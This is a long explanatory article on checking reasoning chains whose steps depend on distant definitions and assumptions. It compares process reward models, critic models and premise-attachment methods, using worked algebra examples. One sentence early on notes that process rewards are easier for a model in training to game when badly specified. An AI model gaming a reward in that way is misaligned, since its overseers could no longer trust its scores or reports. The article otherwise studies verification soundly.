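# Checking reasoning steps that depend on definitions, assumptions and commitments made much earlier

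## How a step can depend on something said much earlier

A reasoning chain is a written sequence of steps that leads from a problem to a conclusion. Examples are mathematical proofs and the steps that large language models (AI systems that produce text) write when they work through a problem before answering. A verifier, or checker, is a person or a model that judges whether the steps are correct. Almost every step depends on premises, which are definitions, assumptions or results from earlier in the chain. The premises are usually a line or two above the step, but sometimes they are forty lines above it. A verifier that compares the step only with its neighbours may then accept it even though it violates a definition, relies on an assumption that no longer applies, or contradicts something the writer settled much earlier.

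People who read proofs have always faced this problem. It now matters in practice for AI because developers train and oversee language models partly by judging their reasoning one step at a time.

### Judging answers and judging steps

Outcome supervision gives a model in training feedback only on its final answer, while process supervision gives it feedback on each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared the two by training reward models, which score another model's output. Human labellers marked the steps of about 75,000 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing about 800,000 labels. Each reward model then picked the best of many candidate solutions to new problems. The one trained on step labels did much better than the one trained on final answers, picking a correct solution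 for 78.2% of the test problems.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off between outcome and process rewards as most researchers see it. Outcome rewards are easy to obtain when a computer can check the answer, but they don't show which step caused success or failure. Process rewards give denser feedback, but they are harder to collect and easier for a model to game if the designer specifies them badly. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that under outcome supervision the learner can read every step and lacks only the step labels. The two kinds of supervision can also overlap. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model writes a verdict on each step and then one on the whole solution. Only the verdict on the whole solution earns a reward, but the step verdicts improve too.

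A process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step of a chain of reasoning. In the usual design, described in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the score for step t depends only on the problem and steps 1 to t. A few designs also use later steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second pass that reads the steps in reverse order. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. The PRM in *ScalePRM* (2025) reads the whole solution and returns a verdict for every step.

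A critic model is a general language model prompted to read a chain of reasoning and report its errors. It is normally given the problem and the whole chain. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave its critics both, and asked for reasons followed by a yes or no for each step.

So both kinds of verifier have access to the earlier text. A standard PRM scoring step 40 has step 3 in its input, so if it misses a conflict between the two, the fault is in how it processed the text. It doesn't have the later steps. Critics did better than PRMs in the *Hard2Verify* tests, which used solutions by leading 2025 models to olympiad problems. On finding the first error, GPT-5 as a critic scored 69.7 out of 100, while the best PRM, with 72 billion parameters, scored 37.3. Even gpt-oss-20B, a critic less than a third that size, scored 45.3. This gap can't simply be attributed to the critics'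 access to later steps, because critics can also write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while the PRMs in the test only produced scores.

### A chain that loses a solution

Suppose we want to find all real numbers x with x² = 3x. The answers are 0 and 3, but the following chain of reasoning finds only one of them.

1. Let x be a real number with x² = 3x.
2. Suppose first that x ≠ 0.
3. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 3.
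4. That finishes the case x ≠ 0.
5. As a check, 3² = 9 and 3 · 3 = 9, so 3 does satisfy the equation.
6. The equation is quadratic, so it has at most two real solutions.
7. Moving everything to one side gives x² − 3x = 0.
8. Since x = 3, the only solution is 3.

Lines 1 to 7 are correct, but line 8 takes x = 3 from a case that has already closed. A verifier who looks back for the source of "x = 3" will find that exact statement in line 3, where it depends on the assumption x ≠ 0. The writer introduced this assumption at line 2 to allow division by x at line 3, and it ended when the case closed at line 4. Logicians call an assumption that has ended discharged, and they call the stretch of argument where it holds its scope, which here is lines 2 to 4. Outside that scope, the writer may keep only the weaker result that if x ≠ 0, then x = 3. At line 8, x could still be 0, which also satisfies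 the equation. A sound chain would open a second case for x = 0 and conclude that x is 0 or 3.

In the 1930s the logician Frederic Fitch devised a way of writing proofs that shows scope by indentation. Every line that rests on a temporary assumption is indented, and once the indentation ends, no indented line may serve as a premise. Ordinary mathematical prose marks scope less visibly. In this chain, only line 4 marks it, and many writers would leave that line out.

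Outcome supervision would catch this mistake because {3} is the wrong answer, though the low reward would not identify line 8 as the source. If the question instead asked for the largest solution, and line 8 read "since x = 3, the largest solution is 3", the step would be just as bad, but the answer would be right and the chain would earn full reward. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the earliest error in 3,400 solutions by open models of the time. Among solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% contained an error when the problems were grade-school ones, and 51.8% did in the subset from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

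Some PRMs share this weakness because their step labels come from final answers. Math-Shepherd, for example, labels a step by estimating how often it leads to the correct answer. Pandit and colleagues object that this score measures whether a step *could* lead to a right answer, not whether the step is right. Line 8 in the "largest solution" version would get a high score.

### Three tasks inside one check

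Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ for "the statement φ follows from the assumptions Γ". Γ, the Greek capital gamma, is a set of statements, and φ is the one under test. The example then comes down to three claims:

- At line 3: x² = 3x, x ≠ 0 ⊢ x = 3. This holds.
- After line 4: x² = 3x ⊢ if x ≠ 0, then x = 3. This also holds.
- At line 8: x² = 3x ⊢ x = 3. This fails, because x could be 0.

Discharging the assumption x ≠ 0 moves it from the left of the ⊢ sign into the statement on the right. Line 8 states "x = 3" without the assumption it was proved under.

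The notation helps because it splits the checking of a step into three tasks that can fail separately. A verifier has to find the premises that belong in Γ, check their scope so that Γ contains only statements still in force, and check that φ follows from Γ. At line 8, the premise is easy to find because line 3 states it, and the inference is trivial because x = 3 follows from x = 3. The step fails only the scope check, so skill at algebra doesn't help a verifier catch the error.

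*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses the same notation for AI checking of proofs. It reserves Γ for statements from the proof itself and has separate sets for outside theorems and for routine background rules. On this account, every statement in Γ must still be in force at the step that uses it. A case assumption expires when the case closes, and a lemma whose proof used that assumption, such as the very small one in line 3, may fail outside the case.

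Finding a step's premises can be the hard part of checking it. Sun works through the standard proof that √2 is irrational in fifteen steps. The writer supposes that √2 = a/b for integers a and b with no common factor, then shows that both must be even, which is a contradiction. Step 7 goes from "a² is even" to "a is even". Sun lists two premises for this step, that a² is even and that a is an integer, and notes that the second is implicit. That a is an integer comes from step 2, where a first appears. This premise is easy to overlook, but the step fails without it. For example, the square of √2 is 2, which is even, but √2 is not an even integer. At step 14, the contradiction depends on the assumption from step 3 that a and b share no factor.

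Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step in a written reasoning chain as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any were removed. They built a method that attaches these premises to each step, partly because the premises may be far back in the chain.

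### Other ways to depend on a distant line

Discharged assumptions are only one cause of error. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a system of many AI agents for long mathematical proofs, lists several ways a proof can fail even though each section looks plausible: the writer used an earlier result under the wrong assumptions, notation or definitions changed between sections, a case was missing, or the conclusion didn't match the original problem.

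Suppose a writer defines an increasing function as one with f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a < b. Thirty lines later, the writer says "f is increasing, so it never takes the same value twice". This is false under the writer's definition, since a constant function counts as increasing, but true under the strict definition in many textbooks, which requires f(a) < f(b). A verifier that knows the textbook definition and doesn't go back to check the writer's will put the wrong definition into Γ and miss the error.

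Letters, like words, can change meaning partway through a chain of reasoning. Suppose the writer expresses an even number m as 2k early on, and much later expresses a different even number n as 2k too. Adding them gives m + n = 4k, so the sum of any two even numbers would be divisible by 4, which is false for 2 + 4. Each line is acceptable alone, but the second use of k conflicts with the first. The verifier prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) covers this fault and the previous one with a single instruction to confirm that the interpretation of every term is unambiguous and consistent throughout.

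A step can fail because of the order in which its variables were introduced, even when nothing has expired or changed. For example, a writer fixes a whole number N at the start, then later introduces an arbitrary real number x and asserts N > x, "taking N large enough". For any given x there is a larger whole number, but N was fixed before x was introduced, so it can't be chosen to exceed x. Taking x = N + 1 refutes the claim. The scope check passes because N and x are both in force, but the inference is invalid because N > x does not follow from anything the writer has established. To notice the error, the verifier has to remember which variable was introduced first.

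A step that uses a theorem depends on the theorem's conditions still holding. For example, a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, has a maximum. A writer may begin with such a function, drop the endpoints at line 12 because some formula breaks down there, and at line 32 pick "the point where f is largest". That point may no longer exist, since a function such as f(x) = x has no maximum once the endpoint 1 is removed. Pandit and colleagues told their human annotators to check, whenever a step uses a theorem or an earlier result, that all of its assumptions hold and that the writer has stated its consequence correctly.

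"Case 2 is similar" can be a subtler version of the same fault. Let a be a nonzero number with ax > a. In case 1, a is positive, and dividing by a gives x > 1. If the proof then says "Case 2, where a is negative, is similar", it is wrong, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality and gives x < 1. The division in case 1 used a > 0 without mentioning it, so a verifier who rereads only that line will miss the premise that case 2 lacks. The phrase can also be harmless. At step 11 of the √2 proof, the writer correctly says that b² is even by the same logic as before. The earlier argument showed that a² is even because it equals 2b², twice an integer, and by step 11 the writer has b² = 2k² for an integer k. The *Hard2Verify* guidelines call such arguments "hand-wavy" but don't forbid them. Annotators had to confirm that the new case meets the assumptions of the old result and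 that the old reasoning still applies.

A missing case is hard to mark when judging a proof step by step, because the error is something the proof leaves out. Under the *Hard2Verify* guidelines, annotators mark the last step of the proof as wrong or, if the gap is in an intermediate result, the step that states that result. In one of their real examples, Claude Sonnet 4 argued by cases on a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist but covered only the case in which a certain integer m is odd. The human annotators noted that the even case was missing, but Seed-OSS-36B, an open model acting as critic, judged the step correct.

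Sometimes a writer contradicts an earlier conclusion. In a puzzle from *SymStep* (2026) about three people and their jobs, the chain correctly establishes that Adam is the engineer, then lists him as the teacher in the final answer a few lines later. A verifier can catch this by keeping track of the earlier conclusion, or by looking for support for "Adam is the teacher" and finding none.

### Length, distance, number of premises and difficulty

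Researchers who measure whether verifiers do worse on long arguments can be measuring any of four things, which can vary independently. Length is the number of steps in the chain. Distance is how far back a step's premise lies. The number of premises is how many earlier statements the step needs at once. Difficulty is how hard it is to see that the conclusion follows from those premises once the verifier has them all.

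In the x² = 3x chain, the length is eight, the distance from line 8 back to "x = 3" is five, the writer relies on one premise, and the inference is very easy. A proof can instead have a short distance and a hard inference. One flawed proof that Sun analyses depends on a false general claim about covering spaces in topology, which the writer states and immediately applies. Distance hardly matters there, but the verifier needs to know some topology.

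Existing benchmarks tend to vary several of the four together. In the *ProcessBench* data of Zheng and colleagues, solutions that contain an error average 5.3 steps on grade-school problems and 8.9 on problems from OlympiadBench, another olympiad-level collection, so longer chains tend to come from harder problems. Within each set of problems, flawed solutions also tend to be longer than sound ones. A verifier may therefore do badly on longer chains simply because the mathematics is harder. Even in the hardest sets, fewer than one in ten chains has fifteen steps or more, so few, if any, could include a step that depends on a premise forty steps earlier.

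The number of steps in an argument depends on the convention used to divide it. The solutions in *ProcessBench* were divided very unevenly, some into many fragments and others into a few dense paragraphs, and the researchers had a language model redivide them before the experts started work. The same argument can therefore be ten steps long or thirty, which changes the number of steps between a statement and a later step that depends on it.

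A solution can score lower just because it has more steps. Lightman and colleagues define a solution's score as the product of the probabilities that each step is correct. If a PRM gives every step 0.98, a ten-step solution scores about 0.82 and a forty-step solution about 0.45.

Distance is easy to vary by itself. Suppose we add forty true but irrelevant lines to the eight-line chain. If they all go before line 1, "x = 3" is still five lines above the step that misuses it. If they go between lines 4 and 5, it is forty-five lines above. Either way, the chain has forty-eight lines, and the bad step comes last and needs the same single premise and the same trivial inference.

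## The view that a step can be checked alone if its premises are attached

On this view, the way to check a long argument is to attach to each step the earlier statements it depends on, then judge the steps one at a time. The verifier reads only the step and its premises, so the problem is the same size whether those premises come from the line above or from forty lines above, and the irrelevant lines in between can't confuse the verifier. This is a premise-restricted check, as opposed to a whole-argument check, in which the verifier reads everything.

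### Proofs in which every line lists its assumptions

Logicians already have a notation for attaching premises to a step. In natural deduction, a style of formal proof, every line is either an assumption or the result of applying a simple rule to earlier lines. In a 1957 textbook, the philosopher Patrick Suppes labelled each line with the numbers of the assumptions behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic*, an assumption gets its own number. A line derived from earlier lines gets all the numbers in their labels, except that a line ending a temporary assumption drops that assumption's number.

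*Beginning Logic* (Lemmon, 1965) uses the same system and distinguishes assumptions, which the writer takes for granted, from premises, which may also be conclusions of earlier stages. Each line has its premises on the right and the assumptions it rests on on the left. The writer may assume anything at any point, true or not. Lemmon concedes that this may seem "dangerously liberal", but the logician only has to make sure that whatever rests on an assumption follows from it.

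Here is the x² = 3x chain in this layout, with ordinary algebra allowed as a rule:

| Rests on | Line | Statement | Obtained from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x² = 3x | assumption |
| 2 | 2 | x ≠ 0 | assumption |
| 1, 2 | 3 | x = 3 | lines 1 and 2, dividing by x |
| 1 | 4 | if x ≠ 0, then x = 3 | lines 2 and 3, ending assumption 2 |
| nothing | 5 | 3² = 3 · 3 | arithmetic |
| nothing | 6 | the equation has at most two real solutions | algebra |
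| 1 | 7 | x² − 3x = 0 | line 1 |
| 1, 2 | 8 | x = 3 | line 3 |

In the prose version, line 4 only said that the case was finished. Now it states the result that still holds after the case ends, and the 2 no longer appears to its left. Line 8 cites line 3, so it takes both of line 3's numbers. But the problem asks for every solution of x² = 3x, so the answer can depend only on assumption 1, and the 2 beside line 8 shows the mistake. If line 8 had only a 1, a verifier could still find the mistake by comparing it with line 3, because the 2 would have been dropped without a step that ended the assumption. Either way, the verifier needs the problem, line 3 and line 8, even if there were four hundred lines between lines 3 and 8.

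Line 8 with its full label is correct, but it proves less than the writer wants. The Logic Notes' *Assumption Glossary* gives the general rule that a proof hasn't established the intended result if its conclusion still depends on an assumption that wasn't part of the original problem.

In one of Fitch's indented proofs, line 8 couldn't cite line 3. Halvorson, in *Dependency and Scope*, points out that Lemmon's system has no such ban. Any later line can cite line 3, but that line then depends on line 3's assumptions too. In a Fitch proof, the verifier has to judge from a line's position on the page, which shows only which assumptions the line could depend on, since a line inside a case may never use the case assumption. In Lemmon's system, the exact list of assumptions appears in a column to the left of each line. Halvorson also proves that this column is redundant, because anyone can recompute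 it from the rules and line numbers cited on the right. A writer who cites every premise and marks where each assumption ends can therefore leave the list to a short program.

The labels also help a verifier check steps that generalise from a variable. Suppose a writer assumes that a whole number a is even, shows that a² is even, and concludes that every whole number has an even square. Lemmon-style rules allow a generalisation from a only if a appears in none of the assumptions that the line rests on. This line rests on "a is even", so the verifier can reject the step without rereading the proof. If the writer first ends the assumption, the result is "if a is even, then a² is even", which rests on no assumptions and holds for every whole number. Definitions can be numbered too. If the writer has to cite the line defining "increasing" whenever a step depends on the word's meaning, the verifier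 gets the right definition.

Checking each line in this way checks the whole proof. Each assumption follows from itself, and each later line follows from lines that have already passed, so if every line passes, the last one must follow from the assumptions listed beside it. The verifier doesn't have to search for contradictions between distant lines. If Adam is the engineer in one line and the teacher in a much later one, and the puzzle itself is consistent, then at least one of the steps leading to those lines is invalid and fails its own check. Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, rely on the same fact.

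The case from logic is therefore very strong, but it applies to proofs in which each step already cites its premises. People and language models usually write reasoning chains without these citations.

### What learning theory means by a local check

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI verifiers, makes a similar assumption that a verifier can check each step locally. The verifier receives the problem and the chain up to some step, and answers yes or no about that last step. If everything before the step is correct, the verifier should answer yes when the step is a valid inference and no when it isn't. If something before it is wrong, the verifier may answer anything. To check a whole chain, one runs the verifier on the first step, then on the first two, and so on, and the first "no" marks the error. The paper also assumes that the class of verifiers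 it considers contains one that always agrees with a perfect judge, such as a human expert.

Balcan and colleagues count the mistakes a learner makes while working out which verifier in the class is perfect. The learner sees one chain at a time, possibly in the worst order an opponent could choose. It guesses where the first error is, then learns the answer. Placing the error too late means accepting a bad step, which is a soundness mistake, and placing it too early means rejecting a good step, which is a completeness mistake. With a million candidate verifiers, a learner that may make both kinds of mistake need make at most 19. A learner that must never accept a bad step can be forced to make as many as 999,999. For the class that Balcan and colleagues use to show this, allowing one soundness mistake reduces the total to one. They give the exact trade-off for every class, in terms of the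 longest run of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner that is allowed a given number of soundness mistakes.

Balcan and colleagues then use the verifier to improve the model that writes the steps. Suppose a model gets each next step right half the time. Its chance of writing forty correct steps in a row is less than one in a trillion. If a perfect verifier rejects each bad step and the model tries again, it needs two tries per step on average, or about eighty for the whole chain. Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for learned, imperfect verifiers, and also for a group of models that are good at different kinds of step. Their result requires a reasonable chance of a correct next step after every correct beginning. They note that this condition fits best when the verifier checks for progress as well as logic. A verifier that checked only logic would accept lines 5 to 7 of the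 x² = 3x chain, which are true but make no progress.

However, checking a step "given the preceding steps" still involves most of the difficulty with distant context. The check is local in that each verdict concerns one step, but the input at step 40 includes all 39 earlier steps. The verifier must work out which of them matter and whether they are still in force, and the perfect verifier in the class can do this by definition.

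The earlier chain defines "increasing" with ≤. The step thirty lines later, that f never takes the same value twice, is wrong under that definition but would be right in a copy that differs only in using <. A verifier that reads only the problem and the last ten lines gets the same input for both chains, so it gives the same answer and is wrong about one of them. A class made up entirely of such verifiers contains no perfect one, so the theorems don't apply to it.

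The theorems count mistakes and don't measure how hard a chain is to read, which isn't a flaw. But they support a verifier that rereads everything just as well as one that reads three selected lines. They justify a premise-restricted check only if we also assume that something can select the right lines.

### Having the solver cite its premises

The model that wrote a chain of reasoning is an obvious candidate to check it. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They first gave it whole chains and asked whether the reasoning was correct. For each of six sets of problems, they used 50 chains that human annotators had judged valid and 50 that they had judged flawed. The model labelled nearly all of them correct. With two worked examples in the prompt, it classified 97% of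 the valid chains and 7% of the flawed ones accurately, an average of 52%, which is little better than chance.

They then had the model write its solutions in a format they call Natural Program, which first lists the facts in the question as numbered statements. Each reasoning step gets the next number and a note of the statements it uses, such as "#4 (by #2)", a plain-English version of Lemmon's right-hand column. To check a step, the verifier receives the text of the cited statements, the step and an instruction to double-check it. With one worked example, average accuracy was 69%. The verifier now caught 54% of the flawed chains but accepted fewer of the valid ones (85%).

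The format and the prompt changed along with the context, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving text out. In a closer test from the same paper, the steps were again in Natural Program format and the prompt again had one worked example, but the verifier was given all the earlier statements instead of only the cited ones. Accuracy was 57%, against 69% with only the cited statements. Most of the difference came from valid chains, of which the verifier accepted 66% with all the statements and 85% with only the cited ones, so the irrelevant text mainly caused false alarms. The worked example mattered even more than the selection, since without it the verifier's accuracy on the cited statements was only 53%.

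Accuracy was 51% with or without restricting the premises on one set of problems, where the task is to join the last letters of a list of words. Ling and colleagues suggest that this is because every step in these problems depends on all the earlier ones, so there is little to leave out.

Two of their examples show how the check depends on the cited premises. In one, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. The model correctly computes 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cites only the second fact, so the verifier rejects the step. The rejection is right by Lemmon's standards, though someone who only wants to know how much it rained would call it a false alarm. In the other, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, receives more pennies, and the question is how many pennies she has now. The model converts the quarters into cents and starts from 267 pennies. The verifier misses the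 error because the step makes sense if "pennies" is a unit of money, and only the rest of the problem makes clear that it means coins. This is a small case of a word used against its established meaning, and the attached premise didn't settle which meaning applied.

### Attaching premises to a finished chain

Most reasoning chains that need checking weren't written in a special format, so Mukherjee and colleagues start with an ordinary chain and add the premises afterwards. They call the result a Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chain (PARC). They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step (verifiability) and contains no unnecessary ones (minimality).

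They compared two ways of finding such a set. In the aggregative method, a model reads the problem, the chain so far and the next step, and lists all the step's premises at once. In the pairwise (or "dyadic") method, the model considers one earlier step at a time and decides whether it is a premise. A forty-step chain takes 40 queries with the aggregative method and 780 with the pairwise method, one for each pair of steps. The pairwise method was also less accurate. On correct solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found 99% of the premises with the pairwise method and 94% with the aggregative method, but only 75% of the steps it selected were really premises, compared with 89% for the aggregative method. The models tended to include indirect dependencies, meaning the premises of a step's premises.

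The full procedure has three stages:

1. A model finds the premises of every step.
2. A model checks each step twice. One check looks at the step with no context at all and asks only whether its calculations are right. The other supplies the problem and the premises, and asks whether the step follows. The prompt tells the model to assume that the premises are correct.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed both checks but one of its premises is wrong, the program marks it as an accumulation error.

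An accumulation error, or inherited error, is a result that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. A native error is a mistake made in the step itself. In this procedure, the program identifies inherited errors from the links, so no model has to recognise them.

The procedure would still have trouble with the x² = 3x chain. A verifier that is given line 3 as the premise of line 8, and must assume line 3 is correct, will find that line 8 follows. The verifier is also given the original problem, so it might detect that 0 is a solution, but the attached premise doesn't help it do so. PARC supplies Lemmon's right-hand column without the left-hand one. The repair looks easy in principle. The links lead from line 8 to line 3 and from there to "suppose x ≠ 0" in line 2, so a program could carry assumptions forward along them just as it carries errors forward. But the program would also need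 line 2 marked as an assumption and line 4 marked as the end of it, and PARC's links don't record either.

### What selected premises did to accuracy

To test the method, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL from two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems), and two training sets, Orca-Math and MetaMathQA. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the solutions. From each source, the researchers sampled about 50 solutions with the right final answer and 50 with a wrong answer. GPT-4o then planted errors in the correct solutions and adjusted the later steps to match. The resulting dataset has 607 solutions, with 764 native errors and 741 inherited errors. OpenAI's o1-preview model labelled the premises of each step and the type of any error. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in 4 and the error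 labels in 5.

Larger models were good at finding premises. With the aggregative method, Llama 3.1 70B found between 96% and 98% of the labelled premises on all four sources, and GPT-4o found between 90% and 94%. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B found only 60% to 73%. Precision, the share of selected steps that were premises, was lower; for GPT-4o it was 86% on GSM8K and 69% on MATH. Mukherjee and colleagues care more about missed premises, because a step with an extra premise can still be verified, while a step with one missing may not be. Some of the recorded misses may be harmless, since a step can have more than one minimal set of premises. For example, lines 1 and 7 of the x² = 3x chain give the same equation in two forms, and a later step could use either.

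The error-detection experiments compared PARC with a baseline in which the model sees all the earlier steps and classifies the current one. Average accuracy rose with PARC for the larger models on every source. GPT-4o went from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH. Qwen 2.5 72B gained the most on GSM8K, going from 63.1% to 80.6%. The smallest Llama model's accuracy on MATH fell from 60.2% to 54.9% with selected premises.

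The GSM8K solutions with wrong final answers show where the gains came from. The figures are the percentage of steps of each kind that the model classified correctly:

| Model and context | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, selected premises | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
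| GPT-4o, selected premises | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The sharp improvement on inherited errors is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence that a shorter context makes a model a better judge. In the baseline, the model has to choose between four verdicts at once and trace inherited errors itself. Under PARC, it answers two narrower questions and a program does the tracing. The baseline's instructions also tell the model to focus only on whether the current step is valid, and to "mark a statement as CORRECT unless you find a specific error". A model that follows this literally will mark many steps with inherited errors as correct, because they follow from the earlier steps.

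The gains on native errors, 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o, better indicate how selecting premises affects a model's judgement, though the prompts differ even there. The test by Ling and colleagues, which varied only the premises, also suggests that selecting them helps, but it used an older model and the improvement came mostly from fewer false alarms.

PARC produced more false alarms than its baseline in most cases. On MATH solutions with the right final answer, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's from 98.6% to 91.8%. The third stage can add to the false alarms. If the verifier wrongly rejects an early step, the program marks every later step that depends on it as an inherited error, so one mistake can leave most of a sound chain marked wrong. On GSM8K, though, GPT-4o did slightly better on solutions with the right final answer when it was given selected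 premises than when it wasn't.

### Short chains, older models and labels from a model

PERL chains average 7.3 steps, and the longest path of dependencies through a chain averages about 6, so most steps build on the one just before. This makes the dataset a poor test of distant context. If irrelevant text harms the verifier, removing it should help more in longer chains, and PERL would understate the benefit. But premises should also be harder to find in longer chains. PERL can't show which effect is larger, and Sun's research-level proofs are a more demanding test.

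The models are also old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 all date from 2024, and their main weakness was that they called steps correct too readily. A newer model that reasons at length before answering may find the relevant premises itself when given the whole chain, in which case selecting them beforehand would help less. The logical argument for attaching premises doesn't depend on the model, but the size of the gain does, so the PARC figures shouldn't be applied to current systems.

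The labels are less of a worry. Five disagreements in 71 is an error rate of about 7%, though the sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. Random labelling mistakes would tend to hide a difference between the two methods. Systematic mistakes could favour one of them, but there is no obvious reason they would favour PARC's restricted checks, because o1-preview labelled errors with the whole solution in view and instructions to compare it with the correct answer. The planted errors are a bigger problem. GPT-4o, with all the earlier steps in view, scored 75.3% on GSM8K chains with planted errors and 53.8% on those with natural ones, so results on planted errors make verifiers look better than they are.

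A harder objection is that a model still has to read the whole chain. In the aggregative method, the model that picks the premises of step 40 reads all 39 earlier steps, and if it overlooks the definition in step 3, the verifier never receives it. Defenders can reply that selecting premises is easier than judging a step, because the selector only has to recognise what the step uses. They can add that several models can pool their selections, and that an extra premise does less harm than a missing one. In PERL, the models' own selections worked almost as well as the reference premises, with the larger models losing at most 3.5 points of average accuracy on any source. But the premises there were usually close to the steps that used them, so the result is little evidence of whether models can find a premise forty steps back.

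## The view that an argument must be read as a whole

A verifier that judges each step separately can find only faults within a single step. The case for whole-argument checks is that an argument can fail even when all its steps are fine. It may leave out a case, rely on a plan that can't reach the goal, or contain two choices that are each acceptable alone but incompatible.

### Five good lines and a false theorem

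Suppose someone claims that n² + n is divisible by 3 for every whole number n, and gives this proof:

1. Let n be a whole number. Then n² + n = n(n + 1).
2. Suppose that n = 3k for some whole number k.
3. Then n is a multiple of 3, and so is n(n + 1).
4. Suppose instead that n = 3j + 2 for some whole number j.
5. Then n + 1 = 3j + 3 is a multiple of 3, and so is n(n + 1).

The proof stops there. The claim is false, because n = 1 gives 2, but no single line is wrong. Lines 2 and 4 are assumptions, and the others follow from their premises. The error is a missing case, numbers of the form 3i + 1. A verifier that receives each line with only its premises will pass all five.

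A bad plan can survive in the same way. Suppose the task is to prove that a sequence converges, meaning that its terms approach a single number. The writer decides to show that the sequence is bounded, and does so in thirty correct lines. But a bounded sequence doesn't have to converge, as 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on shows, so this plan could not have proved the result.

Choices made in different parts of a proof can also conflict. For example, a writer might choose a positive number d below 1/10 at line 5 to make one estimate work, then require d to be above 1/2 at line 35 to make another work. Each condition is fine by itself, but no number meets both, so anything the proof derives from the two together is unsupported.

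### Making the missing check a step

Defenders of step-by-step checking can answer that these proofs are unfinished, and that finishing them exposes the faults. The proof about n² + n has to end with the claim itself, which requires a line such as "every whole number has the form 3k or 3j + 2". A verifier can tell from n = 1 that this line is false, without reading anything else. The convergence proof needs "every bounded sequence converges", and the proof about d needs "some number is both below 1/10 and above 1/2", which are also false. In Lemmon's layout, the missing case is visible even without the extra line, because line 5 still has the assumption n = 3j + 2 beside it.

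Logically, this reply is correct. If a proof must end with exactly the claim, rest on no assumptions beyond those in the problem, and cite everything it uses, then any gap must be in some line.

But a person or model has to write the extra lines, and in the proof about d, that writer has to know every requirement the proof places on d. A writer who overlooks line 5 will write "some number is above 1/2", which is true and passes. The verifier can still catch the conflict if the steps that use "d is below 1/10" cite line 5, but in ordinary prose they usually don't. So someone still has to read the whole argument, though that may not be the verifier.

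Under this reply, the blame also falls oddly on the last line. Making that line explicit shows that the boundedness proof fails, but the thirty lines before it still get full marks. If those marks are used to train a model, they reward it for careful work on a plan that cannot succeed.

### Local and global surveyability

Proving that a list of cases is complete sometimes takes a large piece of mathematics. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in the 1970s with a computer. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 1,500 configurations, and that a map with any of these can be reduced to a smaller map that needs just as many colours.

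In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that no person could survey the four-colour proof, meaning go through it and check it. Bassler (2006), in *The surveyability of mathematical proof*, returned to that debate and distinguished local from global surveyability. Lamberov (2024), in *Three Types of Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, explains the distinction. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can follow how each step leads to the next, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp its structure and general idea. Lamberov considers the four-colour proof globally surveyable, because its main parts and the links between them are clear, but not locally surveyable, because it has far too many steps. The bad proof about n² + n is easy to survey in both senses, and its fault is in the structure.

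Mathematicians made a similar point much earlier. Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, quote Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, as well as whether each is correct. They also quote Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who wrote under that name, for the view that someone who has only verified a proof step by step hasn't really understood it. But these remarks are about understanding, and a verifier doesn't need that, because a complete proof is valid if every line passes, even if nobody knows why it works.

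Grasping the structure of a proof also doesn't settle whether it is correct, so reading for structure can supplement checking steps but can't replace it. In *Checking proofs*, Alama and Kahle quote the mathematician Robin Thomas, who says he and his colleagues tried to verify the Appel–Haken proof but soon gave up. Thomas and his colleagues instead produced a new computer proof with 633 configurations. Lamberov gives a more worrying example, Dehn's lemma in topology. Mathematicians accepted a proof published in 1910, but it had a gap that nobody filled until 1957.

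### Letting later steps affect a score

Because an ordinary PRM scores each step without the later ones, two chains that agree up to step t get the same score for it, however badly one of them turns out. Zhang and colleagues built the Bidirectional Process Reward Model (BiPRM) to remove this restriction. Its forward pass is an ordinary PRM, while its reverse pass scores step t from the problem, step t and the steps after it. A small extra network chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 for each step, and the combined score is

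w × forward score + (1 − w) × reverse score.

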